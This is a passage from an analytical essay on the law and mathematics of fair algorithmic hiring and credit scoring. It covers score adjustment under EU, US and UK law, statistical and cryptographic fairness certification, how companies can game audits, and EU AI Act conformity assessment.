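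In Berlin, the chain could argue that its two applicants are of substantially equal merit, since one point is well within the measurement error. Its case is weaker on the automatic reversal of their order, because the formula does the same to every pair of applicants this close and no fact about either person can change the result. For a final job offer, this resembles the rule in Kalanke. For an interview, the chain has a better argument under Badeck, although that judgment concerned a guarantee for qualified women and did not approve a formula that takes an interview away from a man with a higher score.

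The chain could avoid the dispute by interviewing both. Lowering the cut-off to 64.5 for everyone would add about 24 interviews and would be lawful in all the countries discussed here. The impact ratio would rise only slightly, to 0.68.

Weerts and colleagues argue that correcting a biased score need not be positive action. Direct discrimination requires two people in a comparable situation. If the raw scores understate the ability of group B, applicants from groups A and B with equal scores do not meet that condition. For example, if a validation study finds a bias of 1.6 points, a score of 64.5 in group B is equivalent to 66.1 in group A. A group B applicant with 64.5 is then a stronger candidate than any group A applicant who scored below 66.1. Moving her ahead of them gives her no preference, so the limits from Kalanke and Abrahamsson do not apply.

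This argument is persuasive when the evidence of bias is good. It can't help a company that picked θ = 0.45 to reach a ratio of 0.8, because that company never measured any bias. Even a careful study only establishes an average error, and the model may have scored this particular applicant correctly. The chain would also be taking a considerable risk. If a court rejected the argument, good intentions would not be a defence, because EU law has no general justification for direct discrimination.

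British law permits positive action within narrow limits. Under section 159 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group if she is as qualified as her competitor and the preference is proportionate. The employer must not have a policy of favouring her group, and a fixed θ is such a policy.

Broad score bands are risky too. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified and then favoured those from underrepresented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the candidates were not equal and upheld the claim of Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had rejected. In Britain, the retail chain could prefer the applicant who scored 64.5 only if it had examined both people and really considered them equally qualified.

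### Changing results already known

Ricci is the main American authority on this last stage. On New Haven's exam for fire captains, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenants' exam, 58.1% of white, 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. On both exams, the Black and Hispanic pass rates were far below 80% of the white rate, and no Black candidate could have been considered for the jobs then open.

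Even so, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could not discard the results. An employer may do so because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large disparity alone isn't enough, because the employer might still be able to justify the test. New Haven had evidence that its exams were sound and had never asked for the technical report its test developer was ready to supply.

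In court, the city proposed changing the exam weights from 60% written and 40% oral to 30% written and 70% oral, which would have allowed it to consider three Black candidates. The Court found no evidence that the new weights would have been equally valid, and added that changing them could well have violated section 703(l). The city also suggested rounding scores into bands. The Court replied that adopting bands after seeing the results, in order to raise minority scores, would have been unlawful.

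The new weights and the bands would both have applied to every candidate in the same way. A formula that ignores race can therefore still break section 703(l) if the employer chooses it for its racial effect after seeing the results. This matters for software because rescoring a thousand applicants with a different model takes seconds. If the retail chain scores everyone, sees a ratio of 0.67 and switches to candidate 2 for the same applicants, it is doing roughly what New Haven's lawyers proposed. It should wait until the next round to use the new model. That is hard on the current applicants from group B, who are still scored by a model the chain knows it can improve.

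The chain would have a better case for throwing out its results if it found that the scores did not predict performance at all, because it would then have evidence of a defective test as well as a disparity. But the Court described its exception in a case about discarding results, and section 703(l) has no such exception for changing individual people's scores.

Calabresi (2011), in *United States v. Brennan*, made a similar distinction for affirmative action. New York City's school board had agreed to a settlement that gave extra seniority to minority and female custodians, and white male colleagues challenged it. The appeals court held that the board could not defend this as affirmative action. An employer may set up fairer procedures in advance, but once it has a procedure, it needs stronger evidence before it changes individuals' benefits because of race or sex. The court sent the case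 back to determine whether the board had that evidence.

European law has no separate rule for adjusting scores once the results are known. The usual limits on positive action apply, but they are harder to satisfy then, because an employer that changes the formula after seeing a list of names will struggle to convince a judge that it assessed the candidates objectively. Correcting a plain error, such as a program that misread one university's degree certificates, is lawful everywhere if the employer corrects it for everyone affected.

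### Whether human review is enough

Zehlike and colleagues suggest that an adjustment can stay within the law if a person reviews the adjusted scores before the final decision. EU case law gives this some support. The ruling in Marschall depended on whether the employer considered each candidate individually, and a recruiter who can overrule the algorithm may provide the individual consideration that an automatic preference lacks.

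However, the recruiter must actually review both applications. If she sees only the adjusted scores of 65.4 and 64.9, she will think that the applicant from group B did better and have no reason to reconsider the other applicant. She needs the raw scores, the size of the adjustment, the rest of both applications and enough time to read them. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, which involved a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. That case concerned data protection, but a court hearing a discrimination claim could easily reach the same conclusion about a score if the recruiter approves nearly everything the software proposes.

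Nor can human review rescue a preference that is too large. People made the appointment in Abrahamsson, and it was still unlawful.

In the United States, human review doesn't make score adjustment lawful for employment tests. Section 703(l) forbids the adjustment itself whenever an employer makes it in connection with selecting candidates. The employer violates it as soon as the software changes 64.5 to 65.4, whatever the recruiter does next. Review doesn't help with the general ban on disparate treatment either, since a recruiter who prefers the first applicant because of her ethnicity is also discriminating. New Haven lost its case even though a civil service board had heard witnesses over several meetings before rejecting the exam results.

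A recruiter can still review and correct the raw scores without information about race. For example, if the software penalised an applicant for a gap caused by illness or failed to recognise a foreign qualification, she may correct this for anyone in the same position.

### Insurance, credit and university places

Directive 2004/113/EC made equal premiums for men and women the general rule but included an exception for insurers. In Test-Achats, the Court of Justice struck down that exception because it had no end date and so defeated the purpose of the rule.

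The ruling creates a problem for the proposal that insurers use θ = 1. Suppose the average predicted cost is €380 for women and €460 for men, with equal numbers of each and the same spread. Full adjustment adds €40 to every woman's figure and takes €40 off every man's. A woman and a man who each had a predicted cost of €420 would then pay €460 and €380. Women and men would pay the same on average, but these two customers would pay different prices because of their sex, which the directive forbids. An insurer that wants equal averages should seek them through the design of its model, without using the customer's sex to set the price.

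American credit law has no equivalent of section 703(l), but its general ban on discrimination still stops a bank from adding points for race or sex, so the bank could not swap the two applicants if they were asking for a loan. Regulation B does let a statistically sound scoring system use age as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over, so a bank may give older borrowers extra points. The credit statute also permits special programmes for disadvantaged groups. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to stop for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. A lender should check the final rule of April 2026 before relying on one.

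Using group data to train a credit model raises the same dispute as it does in employment, but section 703(l), which makes the employment case harder, does not apply to credit. A lender still has to explain why race influenced the training.

Universities have even less freedom than employers to adjust scores by race. The University of Michigan gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points on a scale where 100 guaranteed admission, and the Supreme Court struck this down in Gratz v. Bollinger (2003). In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Court also rejected the use of race as one factor in an individual review. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if it treats her as an individual, but it may not add 0.9 points to her score because she belongs to group B, even if an admissions officer reviews her application.

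Courts have been more willing to uphold race-neutral admissions criteria. A selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a policy that reserved places for top students from each middle school. The appeals court in Richmond upheld the policy in 2023, even though its supporters wanted more diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Justice Department has since warned federally funded institutions against choosing neutral criteria as substitutes for race, so a university that redesigns its score should expect a challenge.

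The table shows what an organisation may do at each moment to reduce a disparity by race or sex, as of early December 2026.

| Moment | US jobs | EU jobs | British jobs | US credit | US universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Lawful if everyone takes the same job-related test | Lawful, and sometimes required | Lawful, and sometimes required | Lawful with neutral criteria that are not deliberate proxies | Neutral criteria have survived in court; the Justice Department objects to proxies for race |
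| Training the model with group data | Unsettled; choosing between models carries less risk than training towards a racial target | Probably lawful if the finished model treats the same data alike; privacy law limits the data | Probably lawful on the same condition | Unsettled | Unsettled, with a high risk for race |
| Converting scores by group before ranking | Unlawful for tests under section 703(l) | Lawful only within the limits on positive action, or arguably to correct a proven bias | A fixed formula is unlawful as positive action; a case-by-case preference between equals is allowed | Unlawful outside any special programme that the rules still permit | Unlawful for race |
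| Changing known results because of group | Unlawful to rescore; discarding results needs a strong basis in evidence | Same limits as before ranking, but harder to satisfy | Same limits as before ranking, but harder to satisfy | Unlawful | Unlawful for race |

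## Proving that a model has a fairness property

Once the retail chain has a model it can lawfully use, it may want to prove to a regulator or customer that the model is fair in a stated sense. Every such proof has the form "if these assumptions hold, the model has this property". The mathematics is usually sound, so anyone relying on a proof should spend most of their time checking the assumptions.

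### Testing the data instead of the model

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman and colleagues proposed that an investigator could rule out a large disparity without seeing the model, by testing the data it uses. If nobody can tell from an application which group the applicant belongs to, no rule that uses only the applications can treat the groups very differently.

The investigator needs a measure of how well someone can guess the group. Ordinary accuracy is misleading, because if 90% of applicants came from group A, a person who always guessed "A" would be right 90% of the time. The balanced error rate (BER) avoids this by averaging the error rates for the two groups:

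BER = ½ × [P(guess B | A) + P(guess A | B)]

Always guessing "A" now scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and a perfect guesser scores 0.

The proof turns a biased selection rule into a method of guessing. Guess that everyone the chain selected belongs to group A and everyone it rejected belongs to group B. This is wrong for the 70% of group A who were rejected and the 20% of group B who were selected, so the BER is 0.45. More generally, write β for group B's selection rate. If the impact ratio is 0.8 or less, group A's selection rate is at least 1.25β, and therefore

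BER ≤ ½ × [(1 − 1.25β) + β] = ½ − β/8

So any rule with an impact ratio of 0.8 or less provides a guess at least this good. If the best possible guess has a higher error, no such rule exists. For the retail chain, β = 0.20, so the error threshold is 0.475.

The converse of the theorem also holds. If someone can guess the groups well enough from the data, a rule that uses the same data to select everyone who looks like a member of group A has a ratio of 0.8 or less. But no employer has to use that rule. Real applications contain names, postcodes and schools, so most data would fail the test even if the employer's actual model had hardly any disparity.

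A certificate issued for β = 0.20 covers only rules that select at least a fifth of group B. If the chain later selected only 5% of group B, the threshold would rise to 0.494, and as β approaches zero the test can certify nothing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) notes that a high BER does not by itself rule out disparate impact. For example, a rule that selects six of the 600 people in group A and nobody in group B has an impact ratio of zero, yet guessing each person's group from its decisions gives a BER of 0.495.

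The certificate also requires the best possible guess of people's groups, which can be computationally infeasible to find. Feldman and colleagues approximated it with a standard type of classifier. If someone later invents a better way to guess the groups, the certificate may turn out to be wrong. Feldman and colleagues tried the test on firefighters' exam results from Ricci, German credit records and American income data, including versions they had repaired. A few of the certified data sets still produced ratios slightly below 0.8, probably because they had estimated β from a limited sample.

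### How many applicants a claim needs

The same problem affects any claim based on past applicants. Suppose the retail chain's 1,000 applicants are like a random sample of the people who will apply in future. Its impact ratio of 0.67 is then an estimate, and the usual way to find its margin of error is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, which follows a bell curve more closely than the ratio does. The standard error is

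√(1/80 − 1/400 + 1/180 − 1/600) ≈ 0.118

The logarithm of 0.667 is −0.405, so the 95% interval on the log scale is −0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.118. Converted back into ratios, this is about 0.53 to 0.84. The chain's figures therefore rule out equal selection rates, but not a ratio slightly above 0.8.

Proving that a ratio is above 0.8 takes far more data. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% and 27%, a ratio of 0.9. The chain wants a test that would wrongly certify a model with a true ratio of 0.8 only 5% of the time, and that would give its own model an 80% chance of passing. The bell-curve values for these two requirements are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of people needed in each group is

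n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.70/0.30 + 0.73/0.27) / (ln 0.9 − ln 0.8)² ≈ 2,250

The number changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Higher selection rate | True impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 580 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 2,250 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 8,800 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 17,900 |

Few employers receive this many applications for one kind of job. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, the chain would need about 25,000 applicants in total to certify a ratio of 0.9. It could combine several years of data, but only if the model and the cut-off had stayed the same. Most small employers don't have enough data to tell whether their model has the fairness property.

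Repeating the test raises the chance of passing by luck. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8 and a company tests new applicants every month, it has a 46% chance of passing at least once within a year. A certificate should therefore state how many tests the company ran. *Co-designing for Compliance* recommends setting minimum group sizes and publishing a margin of error with every rate. For group B's selection rate of 20%, the margin is about four percentage points either way.

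### Checking every possible applicant

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. It treats the model as a mathematical formula f and asks whether a protected characteristic s can ever change the decision for someone whose other data x stay the same:

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every possible x and every pair of values s₁ and s₂

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) describes individual fairness as a worst-case measure, so a model fails if it treats even one pair of similar people differently. The developer sets a range for each input, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week, and a program called a solver searches those ranges for such a pair. It may find one, prove that none exists or run out of time. *CertiFair* (2022) presents a verifier that either certifies a network or returns two similar people whom the network treats differently.

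*Fairify* (2022) makes the search easier by dividing the possible applicants into regions and simplifying the network within each one. Its developers tested it on 25 real-world networks. According to *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), 19 were unfair, 6 remained undecided and none was proved fair. Network size is also an obstacle, and *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) reports that earlier methods that check every possible input can handle only a few dozen hidden neurons.

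Zhang and Sun avoid the solver's limits by building the guarantee into the training. They start with a network whose weights are tiny random numbers, which is useless for prediction but easy for a verifier to prove fair. Each training step then changes the weights in a way that provably preserves the fairness property, so the finished network needs no further check. They report good accuracy with deep networks on several standard data sets.

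An exception found by a solver can be powerful evidence. If two applicants have identical data apart from their sex and only the man gets an interview, that looks a lot like direct discrimination. The pair should be realistic, since a solver may invent a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience. A pass is much weaker evidence that a model doesn't discriminate. The customer-service company's model would pass because it never receives anyone's sex, but it would still deduct points for career gaps.

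### When the applicants change

A model that is fair to this year's applicants may be unfair to next year's. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses income data from US states to illustrate how a classifier trained on the 2014 population could become less fair and less accurate by 2018. One response is to set a maximum distance between the old and new populations and calculate the worst result for any population within that distance.

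A simple version needs only arithmetic. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% for group A and 27% for group B, and at most 2% of each group's applicants are replaced. In the worst case, people the model would have rejected in group A are replaced by people it selects, so the group's rate rises to 32%. The opposite happens in group B, whose rate falls to 25%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's then drops from 0.90 to 0.78. If at most 1% of applicants are replaced, the guaranteed ratio is 0.84.

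Guarantees like this exist for several properties. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* gives an upper limit on how far a model can violate group fairness in the new population. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) gives an upper limit on the model's average loss, a measure of its errors, across nearby populations that meet a fairness condition. If no population within the chosen distance meets the condition, the method can't certify anything. Wicker and colleagues guarantee individual fairness for every population within a set earthmover distance of the original. Their method handles networks several orders of magnitude larger than those in earlier work, which had a few dozen neurons.

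All of these guarantees depend on the distance limit someone chose. The chain cannot know in advance whether a recession or a new advertising site will bring in very different applicants, but it can measure the change afterwards and stop relying on the certificate if the change exceeds the limit.

### Proofs about a hidden model

Formal verification normally requires access to the model's weights, which vendors regard as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that a hidden model has some property without revealing anything else about it. The procedure has four steps:

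1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the vendor cannot find different weights that match it.
2. The vendor carries out the calculation that establishes the fairness property, and produces a proof that it did so correctly with the committed model.
3. An auditor, or any member of the public, checks the proof against the commitment.
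4. When an applicant gets a decision, the vendor can also prove that this decision came from the committed model.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a certificate for individual customers. It contains a number ε such that the customer would have received the same decision with any other sex or ethnicity, even if her remaining data had differed by up to ε. A large ε is reassuring only about her own case, because another customer of the same bank may have an ε close to zero.

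In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) prove the same kind of property for networks more than 10,000 times as large. But those large networks classify images, and their only fairness test used a tiny network from the FairProof work. Their reported times also exclude the components that keep the model secret, which they expect to multiply the times by only a small constant.

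Two other systems deal with group fairness. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) checks the decisions that real customers receive. The auditor receives a commitment to each customer's query, so the company can't alter the query later, and then verifies a random sample of the answers. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap between the groups' selection rates without needing individual cases. It uses the model's weights and two facts about each input: how far apart the groups' averages are, and how far individuals can be from their group's average.

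| Work | Property | Largest model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Individual fairness for one customer | About 130 parameters | 1 to 4 minutes per customer |
| Zhong and colleagues | Same decision for all similar inputs, around one case | 2.9 million parameters | About 5 minutes, and 10 seconds to check |
| Franzese and colleagues | Group fairness on real queries | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per query on average |
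| Zhang and colleagues | Upper limit on the gap in selection rates | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

Proofs are therefore feasible for models of the size that employers and banks typically use for scoring. FairZK is the fastest way to prove something about a whole population, but its assumptions are the hardest to meet. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the facts about the inputs from census data, but a retail chain's applicants are not a cross-section of the country. A limit on the gap between selection rates also does little to constrain the impact ratio unless the selection rate is known. If the proven limit is five percentage points, the rates could be 30% and 25%, a ratio of 0.83, or 10% and 5%, a ratio of 0.5.

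### Monitoring without revealing anyone's group

A proof that uses real applicants still requires somebody to know which groups they belong to, and European employers are often not allowed to record this. *Co-designing for Compliance* proposes multi-party computation, in which two organisations calculate a result from data that neither of them can read.

After an applicant learns whether she got the job, she can tell an independent third party, such as a research centre, her ethnic group. The third party turns her answer into a number, say 2, and picks a random number, say 731. It sends the employer 2 + 731 = 733, keeps −731 and deletes her answer. Neither organisation can work out her answer from its own number. Their computers then jointly combine the numbers in encrypted form and reveal only group-level results, such as each group's selection rate. The third party also creates a pair of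 numbers for everyone who declines to answer, so the employer can't tell who took part.

The timing and the third party are meant to help consent count as freely given, which is unlikely if an employer asks for it during an application. The design relies on consent because the study's legal team reads the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data as applying to developing a system but not to monitoring its decisions once it is on the market.

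The Spanish job platform InfoJobs tested the software on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates, and the whole process took about 46 minutes. This shows that the computation is practical on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that the arrangement would work between separate organisations, because InfoJobs simulated the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates had already given it. The design does not protect applicants if the employer and the third party secretly compare their numbers. As with any voluntary form, the resulting rates can also be misleading if some groups answer less often than others.

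### How a valid proof can mislead

The simplest way to misuse a fairness certificate is to have one model audited and then use another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves. Let N be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap between the groups, B the number of cases the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. A company that changes only decisions outside the audit can widen the gap by at least

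(N − B) / s

The retail chain rejected 420 people from group A and selected 80 from group B, so N is 500. If the auditor checks the best possible 100 cases, the chain can still widen the gap by 400/600, or 67 percentage points.

That case is extreme because the chain would have to interview 660 people, but the problem remains if it keeps to 260. A random audit of 100 applicants would include only about 8 of the 80 people selected from group B. The chain could reject the other 72 and interview 72 more people from group A, making the selection rates 42% and 2%, without contradicting any answer it gave the auditor. In experiments with ordinary types of model, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation than the theory allows, and larger audits reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

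A commitment prevents the company from switching models after the audit if the company also proves that each real decision came from the committed model. But Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that if the company knew the audit data in advance, even a sound proof of fairness on that data may not hold for new applicants. The auditor therefore needs fresh, independent test data.

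A company can also keep its model and change the model's answers during an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes statistical parity as the easiest criterion to fake, because it depends only on who is selected, not on whether the decisions are correct. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, half from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of disparity. If the auditor secretly includes 20 cases whose true answers it knows, it will detect the manipulation only about 10% of the time.

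Godinot and colleagues give a real example of this risk, citing a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators made in its advertisement library, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements the regulators would have found. They propose making the company answer many more cases than the auditor needs. The auditor then reads a hidden selection of the answers through an encrypted lookup, so the company doesn't know which cases count. To fake a good result, the company must falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely.

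A company that chooses the sample can mislead the auditor without giving any false answers. Suppose the retail chain gives the auditor its records but leaves out 80 rejected applicants from group B on the grounds that their forms were incomplete. Group B's selection rate becomes 80 out of 320, or 25%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.83. A zero-knowledge proof based on these records would be valid, but it would prove the inflated ratio. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the full log of applications, or use a system like OATH in which the applicants' own commitments show which queries were real.

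A proof may also no longer hold if the company changes the cut-off. The chain's adjusted scores satisfied the four-fifths rule at its usual cut-off but not at a much stricter one. A commitment to the model's weights would not reveal this change, because the weights stay the same. The company should commit to the cut-off too, or the certificate should state the range of cut-offs it covers.

Finally, a company may show the auditor a surrogate, a simpler model meant to explain how the real one works. Suppose the chain presents a short list of rules that agrees with its neural network on 95% of decisions. The network selects 180 people from group A and 80 from group B, while rules with perfect parity would select 156 and 104, so the two can differ on as few as 48 of the 1,000 applicants. An auditor who accepts a surrogate should ask which decisions it gets wrong and which group those applicants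 belong to, because the 5% of decisions on which the two models disagree can account for the whole disparity.

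## What an official certificate attests

A certificate is a signed attestation added to the evidence, and the signer is accountable for it. The EU legal term for the work behind a certificate is conformity assessment, which Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) define in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* as demonstrating whether a product, process, service or organisation fulfils specified requirements. A certificate can't cover more than those requirements do, so a reader should check them before looking at the signature.

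### Assembling a certificate for the retail chain

Suppose the retail chain wants a certificate for candidate 2, the retrained model it plans to use in its next hiring round. In a test on the last round's applicants, the model selects 165 of the 600 from group A and 95 of the 400 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.86.

The certificate has to specify exactly what it covers. "The vendor's hiring software" is too vague, because the vendor may update the software every month and each customer chooses its own cut-off. The chain should name the version of the model, the cut-off, the jobs and branches covered, and what recruiters do with the scores. Recruiters' decisions can change the impact ratio even if the software stays the same. If they replace just ten of the selected people from group B with ten from group A, the ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.73.

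Next come the criteria. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, proposed that neutral agencies certify AI systems with a single number. For each protected characteristic, they take several fairness measures, square each one's distance from its ideal value, and take the square root of the average. The result is the Bias Index (BI). The Fairness Score combines the indices for all m characteristics:

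Fairness Score = 1 − √((BI₁² + … + BIₘ²)/m)

A single score makes systems easy to compare, but it can hide a disparity on one characteristic. The chain's current model has a gap in selection rates of 0.10, where the ideal is 0, and an impact ratio of 0.67, where the ideal is 1. These two measures give it a Bias Index of 0.25 for ethnicity and a Fairness Score of 0.75. If the chain also tests sex and age and finds no disparity in either, the Fairness Score rises to 0.86, even though Group B is no better off. A certificate should therefore report the results for each characteristic separately.

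Someone also has to decide how much disparity is acceptable. Xenidis's report for the Council of Europe, *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2025), counts fairness metrics and thresholds among the design choices that can reflect discriminatory bias. The chain should at least choose its metrics and thresholds before it sees the results, and explain which legal standard they are meant to serve.

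The assessor may be the chain's own staff, a consultant or a certification body. In the EU, a public accreditation body in each country checks the competence of private certifiers. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the role of private assessors because these assessors have contracts with the companies they assess. Accreditation doesn't remove that conflict of interest, so the certificate should disclose who paid for the assessment and what other work the assessor does for the company.

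The assessor then needs a file of evidence:

| Part of the file | Contents for the retail chain |
|---|---|
| Object | A digital fingerprint of the model, its inputs, the cut-off, the jobs covered and the instructions to recruiters |
| Legal standard | The country, sector and protected characteristics, and the date of the law applied |
| Applicants | The full log of 1,000 applications, how the chain learned people's groups and how many declined to answer |
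| Disparity | 165 of 600 and 95 of 400 selected; an impact ratio of 0.86, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.07; figures for subgroups and final offers |
| Relation to the job | A job analysis, the validation study with its correlation of 0.28, and checks for bias in the performance ratings |
| Alternatives | Results for every candidate model, the tolerance set in advance and the reasons for the choice |
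| Adjustment | Confirmation that no score depends on an applicant's group, or the value of θ and its legal basis |
| Human review | The decisions recruiters changed, their reasons and the effect on each group |
| Assessor | Qualifications, fees, other work for the chain and any data it could not see |
| Limits | The expiry date, the events that void the certificate and the results of earlier tests |

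On this evidence, the assessor may report a ratio of 0.86 but can't attest that the model's true ratio is above 0.8, because the interval extends well below 0.8.

A year is a sensible lifetime for the certificate, since each hiring round brings new applicants and new evidence. It should lapse earlier if the chain retrains the model, moves the cut-off, uses the score for another kind of job or starts adjusting scores. It should also lapse if the mix of applicants changes greatly, if there is a large change in how often recruiters overrule the software, or if a court ruling changes the legal standard.

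### The AI Act's route for hiring and credit scores

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk uses. A provider, usually the vendor, is exempt from the high-risk rules if its system does not materially influence decisions. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and predicting how well an applicant will perform is profiling, so a vendor of hiring scores is unlikely to qualify.

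*It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of the Act's fairness rules, identifies three main provisions on discrimination. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Article 15 covers biased outputs only in systems that keep learning after release and may use their own outputs as input.

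The Act does not define bias or set a fairness metric. *It's complicated* stresses that Article 10 concerns the data that go into a model rather than the decisions it produces. A provider might correct its data carefully and still sell a model that selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B. It would have to treat this disparity as a risk under Article 9 and describe potentially discriminatory impacts in its technical documentation, but the provider itself first judges what level of risk is acceptable.

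The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows who checks all this. For hiring, credit and most other uses in Annex III, the provider follows "internal control", which means that it assesses itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies.
3. It checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

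The provider then registers the system in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, according to training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law. The CE marking on a hiring score is therefore the provider's own statement, and no outside body has to examine the model first. An authority may inspect the file later, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

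A notified body, an outside assessor designated by a public authority, must examine a biometric system if the relevant European standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them. Missing standards don't trigger this requirement for hiring and credit-scoring systems. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems without new legislation from Parliament, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

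A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A customer can become a provider by substantially modifying the system, selling it under their own name or changing its purpose. If the retail chain buys a score and adds the Continuous Fairness Algorithm, it may take on all the vendor's duties, because the vendor never assessed the adjusted scores. The chain should ask the vendor to test and document a range of values for θ in advance.

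Before banks use a high-risk credit score, they must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this for a hiring score, which is odd given that EU equality law covers more characteristics in employment than in lending.

### The dates and standards now in force

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including hiring and credit scores, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. One reason given in the regulation for the delay is that standards were late.

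Many systems will remain exempt from conformity assessment after December 2027. A vendor that lawfully put a hiring model on the market before that date can keep selling it without an assessment until the vendor significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a vendor could retrain an exempt model for years while the model's scores for each group drift.

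The amendments also settle who may use sensitive data to look for bias. Article 4a replaces Article 10(5) and includes the proposed extension. The retail chain may now measure ethnic disparities itself if this is strictly necessary and it meets all the safeguards, but the article doesn't require it to.

Two of the safeguards make outside certification harder. No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, so an assessor who wants to recalculate the selection rates may be unable to see applicants' ethnicity. Ruohonen reached the same conclusion about the original rule for developers sharing such data with overseas researchers. The chain must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so only group totals may be left by the time a rejected applicant sues. Before deleting the data, the chain should agree with the assessor on a method that reveals only totals and have the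 assessor watch the calculation.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies. Once the Official Journal cites it, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the parts of the Act that the standard covers (Data Protection Report, 2026). Following a standard is voluntary, but few companies will want to invent their own method and defend it.

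So far the Act has one harmonised standard, for quality management systems. It covers how a provider in any sector organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. A provider can therefore have officially recognised quality management procedures even though no harmonised standard yet specifies how to test for bias.

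The bias standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its main requirements. The provider starts from the characteristics listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and identifies the groups at risk. For each risk, it chooses and justifies a metric, and it sets tolerances before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

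The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, which must show that its system's results are acceptable. This improves on a test that a company can pass because it has too little data to reveal a problem. But the result still depends on the tolerance the provider chooses. Candidate 2 would fail with a tolerance set at an impact ratio of 0.8, because the interval extends down to 0.69, but the same model and data would pass with a tolerance of 0.65. Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a provider from loosening it after a bad result, but the provider can still choose a lenient one at the start.

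The draft would require testing of data and outputs but only recommend testing of real-world outcomes. The provider could therefore certify the software's 0.86 without discovering that the chain's recruiters had reduced it to 0.73. But mandatory output testing goes beyond what Article 10, read strictly, requires. *It's complicated* warns that standards bodies must stay within the law and that their work can create a false sense of safety. The risk duties in Article 9 give output testing a better legal basis than Article 10, so the final standard should refer to them.

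Napolitano's main objection is that only the provider and the authorities will see the bias profile. Applicants will have no right to know in advance which fairness goal a provider chose or how much disparity it accepted. There are also complaints about how the standards are developed. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write them. The request is reasonable, because these organisations' committees will in effect decide much of what European companies have to test.

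### Whether conformity binds a court

If a rejected applicant sued the chain in Berlin after December 2027, the judge would have to apply the equality directives' test of indirect discrimination even if the vendor had followed every harmonised standard and its software carried the CE marking.

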